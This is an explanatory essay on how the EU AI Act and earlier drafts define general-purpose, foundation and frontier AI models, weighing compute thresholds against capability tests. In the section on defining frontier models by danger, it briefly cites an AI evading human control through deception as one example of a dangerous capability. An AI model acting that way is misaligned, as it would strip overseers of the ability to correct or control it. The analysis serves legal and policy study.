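# Defining foundation and frontier models in law: the EU AI Act and the problem of measuring capability

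## What a legal definition of an AI model has to do

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as translating, programming or answering questions. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Researchers and policy writers coined both terms. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have looked for legal equivalents, because they cannot put duties on the makers of the most powerful models without a way to identify those models. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines neither term. Its rules cover "general-purpose AI models" and put extra duties on the makers of those "with systemic risk".

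A company that has trained a model and wants to sell access to it in Europe needs to know before release whether the Act's duties apply. If it finds out only afterwards, it may already be in breach. A usable definition therefore has to pick out the right models by a property that the company can measure before release.

### Models, systems and training compute

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. An AI system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with an interface, conventional software and sometimes sensors. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 is a model that powered it. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the EU's approach as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

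The EU AI Act leaves the boundary between AI models and AI systems somewhat unclear. Its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, cover "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that a legal definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions, without circularity or unstated assumptions, so that a non-specialist can decide from the text alone what it covers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model falls short of this standard because it describes one as an AI model with certain further traits, leaving "AI model" itself undefined.

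The gap probably matters less in practice than the question of when one model becomes another. Developers usually begin with a long pre-training run on a large body of data, then refine the model in several stages, often even after release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the same developer does from the start of the large pre-training run as part of a single model's life. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

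Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. For many language models a developer can estimate the total with a short formula, which the guidelines reproduce:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

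Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their text. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two for the model to make a prediction and about four for the training procedure to work out how to correct it. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use.

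Lawmakers care about what a model can do and, ultimately, the harm that may follow, and they use compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is one step further removed. The paper therefore accepts compute as a first filter for scrutiny and some precautionary measures, but rejects it as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) also want compute used only as a filter, and they consider it the best one at present because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it.

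A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, comes closer to measuring capability, but developers can run one only on a model that already exists. They have to plan and reserve compute before training begins, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. The Commission also accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the trend across smaller models, but such a forecast is a much weaker basis for a legal decision than a count of operations. The company in the example can therefore usually know before release whether it will cross a compute threshold, but it can only predict whether its model will rank among the most capable.

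A rough proxy is more tolerable when the law uses it as a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that holds unless the party concerned shows that it is wrong in its case. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities that put it in the upper tier. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will meet it. It may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission places the burden of evidence on the provider, which knows the model best and gains most from an exemption.

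### Catching too much and catching too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers models it should not, and under-inclusive when it misses models it should cover. The Commission's guidelines contain a clear example of over-inclusion. Their rough indicator of a general-purpose model is a compute threshold combined with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A model built only to transcribe speech and trained with 10^24 FLOP satisfies this indicator, because it produces text and exceeds the threshold, even though it does only one job. The Commission says such a model falls outside the definition because the Act's wording on generality takes precedence over the indicator.

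Under-inclusion often occurs because developers find more efficient ways to build capable models. The 3.8-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 outperformed much larger models on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions, which researchers attribute to better data and design. Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, which transfers much of the parent's capability using little compute. The guidelines let a provider exclude the compute used to train the parent from its total, so the smaller model can fall far below a threshold that its parent exceeds.

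Of these errors, wrongly including a harmless model is more likely to be corrected than missing a capable one, because a company whose harmless model lands in the upper tier has a strong reason to contest it. The developer of a capable model below the threshold has no such reason to come forward, so the regulator must find the model itself. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model, placing it in the systemic-risk tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Designation can make up for the models a threshold misses only as fast as the regulator learns about them.

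*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. Definitions must be precise, understandable, and neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and they should also be practicable and flexible. Several of these requirements come from general legal principles. In the EU, precision follows from the principle of legal certainty, and how much over-inclusion a court will tolerate depends on how it applies the principle of proportionality. The requirements conflict with each other. A precise number is easier to apply than a flexible phrase, but harder to keep accurate as the technology changes.

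A definition can become both too broad and too narrow over time. In 2019 researchers regarded BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters and about 3.3 billion tokens of training text, as very large. Four years later Llama 2, a leading model from Meta, had about 200 times as many parameters and about 600 times as much training text. A threshold that covered only the largest models of 2019 would by then have covered many ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models that matter.

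### Exact rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes the outcome in advance with a test anyone can apply, and a standard, which states the aim in general terms and leaves its application to later judgement. "More than 10^25 FLOP" is a rule, while "as capable as the most advanced models" is a standard.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) compares rules with what lawyers more often call standards, which it calls "principles", as ways of regulating frontier AI. The paper is more about how companies must behave than about which companies the law covers, but most of its points also apply to definitions. Rules give more legal certainty. They are usually easier to verify, and cheaper to enforce because the regulator need not decide case by case. They also encourage box-ticking and the search for loopholes. For example, a developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping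 training just short of it, or by improving its model with compute that it does not have to count. Principles leave more room for both good and arbitrary judgement, and a company may not know which it will get until the regulator has decided.

Even an exact threshold leaves some uncertainty, because training compute has to be measured, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. An open standard such as "as capable as the most advanced models" leaves much more uncertainty, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how close counts as equal, and keep track of what competitors release.

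The usual advice is to combine the two in layers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends that legislation fix only the outer boundary and leave detailed tiers to secondary instruments, such as delegated standards and guidance, which officials can revise without reopening the statute. It also recommends describing what a technology does instead of how it works, since methods change faster than functions. A compute threshold conflicts with the second recommendation because it measures how a developer built a model. The AI Act is layered in roughly this way. Its definitions use open language, the compute presumption supplies a number, and the Commission can change that number through a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure.

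Layering can leave a company unsure today whether the Act treats its model as general-purpose. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no specific criteria that providers could use to check their own models, and it offers its indicator to fill the gap. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines give a company a good prediction of how the Commission will enforce the law, which is very useful in practice but falls short of legal certainty.

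### What hangs on the definition in the EU

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now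 inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). It can also demand access to a model for evaluation and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Five test models

Definitions that look similar can classify real models quite differently. Five models illustrate this, each chosen because it tests a definition in a different way.

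- BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from broad data and adapts well to many language tasks, but by current standards it is tiny.
- Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, is a very large general-purpose language model whose training compute Meta has published.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made in 2025 by distillation, training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own much larger R1.
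- ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale presented in 2024, generates proteins instead of ordinary text, so that its capabilities are advanced but confined to biology.
- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, is among the most capable models of its time, and because OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, outsiders can only estimate on which side of a compute threshold it falls.

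## The European Parliament's 2023 definition of a foundation model

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by the use their provider intended, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and made the provider of the finished system responsible for compliance. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which prints the Commission's wording beside the Parliament's amendments, shows that the draft mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but is not binding by itself. Under the recital, these suppliers were to cooperate with the system's provider "as appropriate", which in practice left the matter to contracts.

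A model that can translate, program and answer medical questions fits this scheme badly, because its maker does not choose what most customers use it for. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was the first EU institution to propose a remedy. On 17 May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, the governments discussed a French draft that defined "general purpose AI systems", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, as Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position defined such a system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or question answering, and that others may build into many further systems.

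ChatGPT, released six days earlier, fits this description. So does a program that only recognises speech, because the Council's wording depends on how many products can use a function and hardly at all on how many functions one system has. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would decide later how the rules for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose ones, in an implementing act (a measure that sets out how to apply a law). A provider that excluded all high-risk uses in good faith would be exempt from those rules. The industry federation BusinessEurope objected that such broad regulation contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, and pointed out that the Commission's draft had left these systems out.

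### A term from Stanford

The Parliament preferred "foundation model", a term from a report that more than a hundred Stanford researchers published in August 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defines it as any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, meaning the particular jobs they later use it for. The training generally uses self-supervision at scale, in which the exercises come from the data itself, without human labelling. BERT, for example, learned by guessing words that Google had removed from sentences. The report's first three examples of foundation models are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, which relates images to text.

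The Stanford group wanted a name for a change in how people build AI. By 2021 almost all leading language models were adaptations of a few large ones such as BERT. Adaptation gives developers a great deal for little effort, but every adapted model may inherit the defects of the original. The group considered "general-purpose model", the name EU law later returned to, but rejected it because it does not convey that these models are unfinished and need adaptation. A capability test would not have suited the group's purpose, because a mediocre model is as much a foundation as an excellent one if many others depend on it.

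### The Parliament's wording

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". A model must meet all three conditions. The text reads "AI system model", probably a drafting slip, which blurs the distinction the Parliament was trying to draw between systems and models. California later reused the wording almost unchanged.

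The Parliament took "broad data at scale" from Stanford's definition but applied "at scale" to the data rather than to self-supervision. It didn't specify how much data was needed or which subjects the data must cover. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tried to define "broad" more precisely in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published the following month. They suggested that data is broad if it bears on many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a large web crawl would qualify but a collection of weather records would not. They still thought the concept might be too vague for regulation. One alternative they mention is to list model types or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics, and count any model that shows them as a foundation model.

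The Parliament added the phrase "designed for generality of output", which is the least clear of the conditions. It might refer to the developer's intention, in which case a company could try to leave the category by announcing a narrower purpose. A recital suggests that it refers to the training method instead, describing algorithms "designed to optimize for generality and versatility of output". That reading is harder to evade, but it has a problem that Stanford's definition avoids, which is that developers did not design some of the abilities that make these models useful. Bommasani and colleagues note that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a plain description of it, though its developers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it.

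A model can meet the adaptability condition even if it performs badly at every task when released, as long as further training can adapt it to many tasks. The definition sets no limit on how much training that may take and no standard for the result. A recital does exclude pre-trained models that are developed for a "more limited set of applications" and cannot be adapted widely, on the ground that they are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable.

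### How it classifies real models

No regulator ever applied this wording, so the table gives a reading of it and not a record of decisions.

| Model | Broad data at scale | Designed for generality of output | Adaptable to many distinctive tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes, by the standards of 2018 | Arguable | Yes | Probably covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
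| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes, through the Qwen model it started from | Yes | Yes | Covered, but who is the provider? |
| ESM3 | Broad within biology | Within biology | Many tasks in one field | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |

The only real reason to doubt that the definition covers BERT is its output. BERT fills gaps in text rather than writing it, so a developer has to adapt it before it can sort emails or pick out names. But the Parliament took most of its definition from researchers who named BERT as a leading example, so excluding it would be a strained reading. The definition also plainly covers GPT-4, the most prominent model of mid-2023. By the previous section's formula for training compute, one pass through BERT's 3.3 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, lists GPT-4 among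 eight models that 2024 estimates put at 10^25 FLOP or more. Even if Google had made a hundred passes through BERT's data, GPT-4 would have taken more than ten thousand times as much compute.

The Parliament's text would have given providers of BERT-sized models the same basic duties as providers of models like GPT-4. Only providers of models used to generate content, such as GPT-4, would have had further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. A start-up that put a BERT-sized model on the market would have had to show how it had reduced foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, set up a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation for ten years. These duties would have applied even if the model was open-source, because the Parliament expressly excluded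 foundation models from its exemption for open-source components.

The phrase "at scale" might eventually have excluded BERT. If a court measured scale against current practice, BERT would now be too small to qualify, as would many newer models. If the court treated the scale of 2018 as sufficient, the category would grow with every cheaply trained model that followed. The wording supports either reading. The advantage of omitting a numerical threshold is that the 2023 definition covers GPT-6 Astra, released three years later, without amendment, though nothing in it distinguishes that model from BERT.

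The definition handles the DeepSeek model better than a compute threshold would. It does not depend on how much compute the distillation took, and the recitals include "various methods" of training, among them supervised learning, which covers training on another model's answers. However, the definition leaves unclear whether DeepSeek has made a new foundation model or only adapted Alibaba's, and therefore which company owes the duties.

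ESM3 is the hardest of the five to classify. Bommasani and colleagues list protein sequences among the kinds of data to which researchers apply much the same methods as to text, and they expect this to lead to foundation models for many kinds of data. On that view, a model that handles many tasks in protein science could well be a foundation model for biology. But Anderljung and colleagues consider a model that only generates music to have a much narrower range of uses than a language model, and the same seems true of a model that generates proteins. The wording of the recital on narrow models might exclude ESM3, but the stated rationale for the exclusion does not apply, because there is little reason to think that a large protein model is easier to interpret than a language model of the same size.

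Specialised language models raise a milder form of the problem. *AI Foundation Models Explained* (2023), a paper from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, describes BloombergGPT as a foundation model, although its developer trained it on financial data for financial tasks. BloombergGPT is an easier case than ESM3 because it works in ordinary language, so others could probably adapt it to tasks outside finance. The definition again leaves whoever applies it to decide how far outside finance the model would have to reach.

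### Why it names no capability and no number

The Parliament never explained why it left high capability out of the definition. Readers can infer reasons from the concerns recorded in its recitals, some with more confidence than others.

Parliament's best documented concern was the supply chain. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* reports that when Parliament's committees first adopted the wording, they cited the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems". Parliament then wrote in its recitals that companies building on a foundation model have no control over its development, that this creates an imbalance of power, and that the model's maker should therefore take a fair share of the responsibility. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a small model needs to know about its training data as much as it would with GPT-4,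 and a definition limited to the most capable models would have left the company without that information. Including BERT was a mistake only if the definition was meant to identify the most powerful models rather than to spread responsibility along the supply chain.

The recitals also show that Parliament wanted wording that does not depend on a particular technology. They cover models that handle one or more kinds of data and are trained by various methods, and they acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about how foundation models will evolve. This would explain why the definition has no compute figure, which would reflect the training methods of its day, but not why it has no capability test. Capability is about as technology-neutral a property as a law could use.

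A capability test would have needed an accepted way to measure capability, and the Parliament knew that there was none. It wrote that expertise in assessing foundation models was "lacking" and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It did require providers to take account of the latest measurement methods, including official benchmarking guidance, when fulfilling their duties. The Parliament was thus willing to use immature measures to judge how well a provider complied, but not to decide who had to comply. It is a plausible inference that this distinction was deliberate, since an unreliable measure does more damage when a company's legal status depends on it.

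The Parliament also defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources above "a very high threshold". It gave no figure, and neither the definition of a foundation model nor the article on the duties of its provider refers to the term. The Parliament may not have needed a figure, because its basic duties applied to every foundation model and its additional ones to those that generate content, so it did not have to separate the strongest models from the rest. This is a simpler explanation than a failure to agree on a number. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who trace the history of such definitions, describe how that changed in the later negotiations. The Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, the Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct, and the Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact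 capabilities. The final Act has tiers, so it had to define where the upper one begins.

### Defining frontier models by danger

*Frontier AI Regulation* starts from the risk of severe harm to the public and uses the Stanford definition only as a base. In it, Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

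The word "could" matters because many of the white paper's safeguards apply during development, before anyone knows what the model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would take effect too late. The paper found no such capabilities in the models of 2023, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art foundation models might have them.

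This sorts the test models quite differently. BERT no longer qualifies. GPT-6 Astra qualifies because it is state of the art, and Llama 3.1 405B probably would have qualified on its release. The distilled DeepSeek model was behind the leaders from the start, so it would qualify only if someone showed that it could be dangerous. If ESM3 counts as a narrow model, it is excluded however dangerous its capabilities, because the paper leaves narrow models to more targeted rules. If it counts as a foundation model for biology, a danger confined to biology would be enough to include it. The vagueness of "foundation model" therefore carries over into "frontier model". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids this difficulty by counting models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains". It too defines the frontier by capability, without fixed thresholds for parameters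 or compute, which is workable for a research report that imposes no duties.

Such a definition is hard to apply in law before the model exists. A developer planning a large training run can forecast the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, because loss falls fairly regularly as compute, data and model size increase. But the developer cannot tell from the loss whether the finished model will be able to plan the synthesis of a toxin. As models grow, their performance on particular tasks may improve suddenly or get worse for a while. Some researchers regard the sudden jumps as an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress towards a correct answer. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would predict it. They conclude that no rigorous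 method can establish in advance whether a planned model will have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

They acknowledge that their definition is not precise enough for regulation, and they discuss ways to make it so in an appendix. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but developers would not know before training whether a model would acquire one, and the regulator might keep adding to the list. The law could instead exempt any model that developers expect to perform worse than one already shown to be safe, which would let the boundary move as evidence came in. But developers could be wrong, because a model trained with less compute and data than its predecessor may still outperform it if it uses a better algorithm.

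The paper's definition starts from danger, but it has to work in advance, and the easiest option for a developer to apply is a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size would have cost close to $100 million or more at the time, so a company that reached the threshold could presumably afford to comply. To keep pace with better algorithms, the authors suggested that the threshold might fall by a formula based on new models' benchmark results, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. They also recognized that someone could release a model just below the threshold for others to train further. None of the approaches seemed fully satisfactory to them.

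### The case for measuring capabilities directly

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, in a paper from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, compared the terms used by all three institutions before the final agreement. They conclude that a definition of foundation models should rest on general-purpose capabilities, assessed by standardised evaluation. They argue that advanced capabilities, and the risks some of them bring, justify policymakers' attention, so the law should apply to those capabilities rather than to something that tends to accompany them, such as size. They consider size a poor substitute because BERT, once seen as very large, is now seen as tiny, Phi-3 performs well despite being small, and what counts as large differs between text, images and sound. A definition based on scale would need a mechanism for quick revision.

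They sketch an alternative in which a foundation model is one that is inherently able to perform a wide range of distinct computational tasks competently. This resembles the Parliament's wording, but it depends on what a model can already do rather than what it can be adapted to do. BERT can be adapted to many tasks, but until then it does little besides fill gaps in text. The Parliament's definition therefore covers it, while a test of competent performance on the model as released would almost certainly exclude it. The distilled DeepSeek model would have a good chance of passing such a test, whatever its training had cost.

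To apply the idea, a regulator would need a taxonomy of tasks, a minimum number of tasks that a model must perform, and a required level of performance on each. None of these existed in an agreed form. The JRC paper describes benchmarks as the key tool for identifying capabilities, but acknowledges that researchers were still developing and validating them for foundation models. The regulator would also have to decide how to divide tasks in the taxonomy, which testing cannot settle. If the taxonomy listed predicting a protein's structure, designing an enzyme and estimating the effect of a mutation as separate tasks, ESM3 might qualify as general. If it grouped them under "biology", ESM3 would be credited with only one task. The final Act refers to competent performance across a wide range of distinct tasks, but its definition does not list the tasks or set a required level of performance.

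## The final AI Act: general-purpose models and "high-impact capabilities"

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. One of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks was whether model makers should have duties of their own, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal. The Parliament wanted rules for every foundation model, while the Council's December 2022 position extended certain requirements to general-purpose AI only for high-risk uses. The compromise drew on proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which chaired the Council at the time. It sets basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and further duties for providers of the most capable ones.

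The two tiers resemble the EU's Digital Services Act, which places general duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on very large platforms and search engines. Providers can argue that their model poses no systemic risk, much as companies can contest their status as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that the negotiators included this right because they knew so little about the risks specific to highly capable models. They also had no agreed measure of capability, whereas regulators can count a platform's users.

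The split spared small developers, such as a start-up with a BERT-sized model, most of the obligations they would have had under the Parliament's text. But the Act now needed two definitions, and the definition of the upper tier makes a company's legal status depend on how capable its model is, which the Parliament had avoided.

### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

Article 3(63) defines the lower tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but it changed the list of definitions only for safety components and company sizes, so the original wording still applies. The table shows that wording beside the Parliament's version.

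| Parliament, June 2023 | Article 3(63) | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "trained on broad data at scale" | "including where" the model is "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | A condition becomes an example |
| "designed for generality of output" | "displays significant generality" | What the model does counts, not what its maker designed it for |
| Adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | The model must already be able to do the tasks |
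| No equivalent | "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Downloads and online services count alike |
| No equivalent | Suitable for integration into "a variety of downstream systems or applications" | The supply chain enters the definition |
| No equivalent | Excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" | Laboratory experiments fall outside |

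How a developer trained the model now matters much less. The words "including where" make the training phrase only an example, so a model trained on modest or specialised data can still qualify if it turns out to be general. Nobody has to decide anymore what makes data "broad", a question Anderljung and colleagues had been unable to settle. "At scale" again describes self-supervision, as it did in the Stanford definition, but now has little effect on which models qualify.

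Because the definition now uses "displays" instead of "designed for", a company cannot avoid the category by announcing a narrow purpose. Abilities that the developers never planned also count, such as GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a description. The drawback is that a design document no longer establishes whether a model belongs in the category, so someone has to examine the finished model.

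The largest change is that the definition is now based on competence instead of adaptability. The new wording is close to what Fernandez Llorca and colleagues had proposed, and it classifies the test models in much the same way. The distilled DeepSeek model, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-6 Astra qualify. BERT almost certainly no longer does, and ESM3 remains doubtful.

"Significant", "competently" and "wide" are all matters of degree, which the Commission's guidelines try to make workable with a compute figure.

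### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on a model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the December 2023 agreement as requiring both reach and harmful effects, whereas the final text requires only one of them.

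Linking systemic risk to high capability may leave out some familiar harms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether known risks of smaller models would fall outside the definition even if they became systemic, using GPT-4 as its example. OpenAI's list of that model's risks includes false statements, bias and loss of privacy, as well as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Much weaker models also give biased answers. If thousands of recruitment tools used one such model, the harm could be widespread, but it would hardly be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models.

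A model's classification doesn't begin with any assessment of harm, however. Under Article 51(1), as the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives it, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it meets either of two conditions:

- It has high-impact capabilities, which someone has to evaluate with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks.
- The Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

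"Systemic risk" is therefore mainly a label for high capability, and a provider that wants an exemption has to raise the question of actual risk itself. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the tier automatically, and its provider must recognise this and notify the Commission, whereas a designated model enters only when the Commission decides.

The automatic route is difficult to apply because Article 51 names no tool, indicator or benchmark. It requires the Commission to "supplement" benchmarks, although it lists none, and to amend the "thresholds" in its first two paragraphs, although the first contains none. The version consolidated on 27 July 2026 still reads this way. The only figure a provider can use is in the second paragraph, which presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP.

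Negotiators had many benchmarks to choose from when they reached their deal. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists four public leaderboards and describes HELM, a project that evaluates language models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The article names cost and access to data as obstacles to such testing. Even with better access, the choice among measures like HELM's would partly determine which models count as the most advanced, because the most accurate model may not be the fairest or the most efficient.

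### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in full in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria differ in how much they leave open. In the table, an "open measurement" is something testers could measure once someone has chosen a method.

| Criterion | Type | What the annex specifies |
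|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Number | No threshold |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Number for size, open measurement for quality | Suggests counting tokens, which captures only size |
| (c) Training compute, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy | Number, often an estimate | No threshold in the annex itself |
| (d) Types of input and output, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Plain fact for the types, open measurement for the thresholds | Gives biological sequences as an example |
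| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Open measurement, with judgement in weighing the results | Mentions tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| (f) High impact on the internal market through reach | Judgement, assisted by a number | Presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Number | No threshold |

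The criteria that are easiest to count are the least informative about what a model can do. Parameters, tokens and compute describe how a developer built the model, and user numbers describe how popular it is. Criterion (e) and the thresholds in (d) concern capability itself, but the annex names no test for either. A provider can therefore assemble most of the figures the Commission would consider and still be unable to predict its decision.

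Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, complains that it is unclear whether the list is exhaustive or selective and how much weight each criterion carries. The first doubt seems too strong. The annex says that the Commission "shall take into account" the criteria, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage calling for an "overall assessment" of them, so the Commission presumably has to consider them all. But Carey is right that the weights are unclear. Carey also gives a figure of one million for registered end-users, which does not appear in the annex.

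Criterion (f) is the only one that attaches a legal consequence to a number, and it leaves unclear whether popularity alone can put a model in the upper tier. Recital 111 suggests that it can, since it treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1) also allows designation for an equivalent "impact". But Article 3(65) covers only systemic risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular chatbot with mediocre capabilities would have a reasonable argument against designation. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine reach separately in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the JRC. The number in criterion (f) suits online services better than models like Llama 3.1 405B, which a business can download and run without registering as a user.

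### Comparing models with a moving frontier

The upper tier is defined relative to the best models of its time. In its published answers about general-purpose models, the European Commission refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". That description fitted GPT-4 in mid-2023 and fits GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, with no amendment to Article 3(64) needed. A fixed compute figure, by contrast, becomes outdated as methods improve.

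The wording of Article 3(64) allows a model to leave the class without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and ranks among the most capable when its provider releases it. Two years later, several competitors are far ahead. The model no longer matches the most advanced ones, so it no longer has high-impact capabilities, although the novice can still use it in the same way.

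There is a reasonable case for letting such a model leave the category. If everyone can use stronger models, an older one adds little to the total danger, and defences may have improved since its release. But this assumes that the newer models will help with the same dangerous tasks. If their developers have trained them to refuse or restricted who can use them, the older model may be easier to misuse, particularly if people have downloaded it and nobody can withdraw it.

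Other parts of the Act narrow this gap. A model's training compute never decreases, so a model above 10^25 FLOP remains subject to the presumption, though its provider could try to argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. Under recital 111, the provider of a designated model can submit a reasoned request for reassessment, which the Commission may decline. The gap is therefore widest for an efficiently trained model that entered the tier only because of its measured capabilities.

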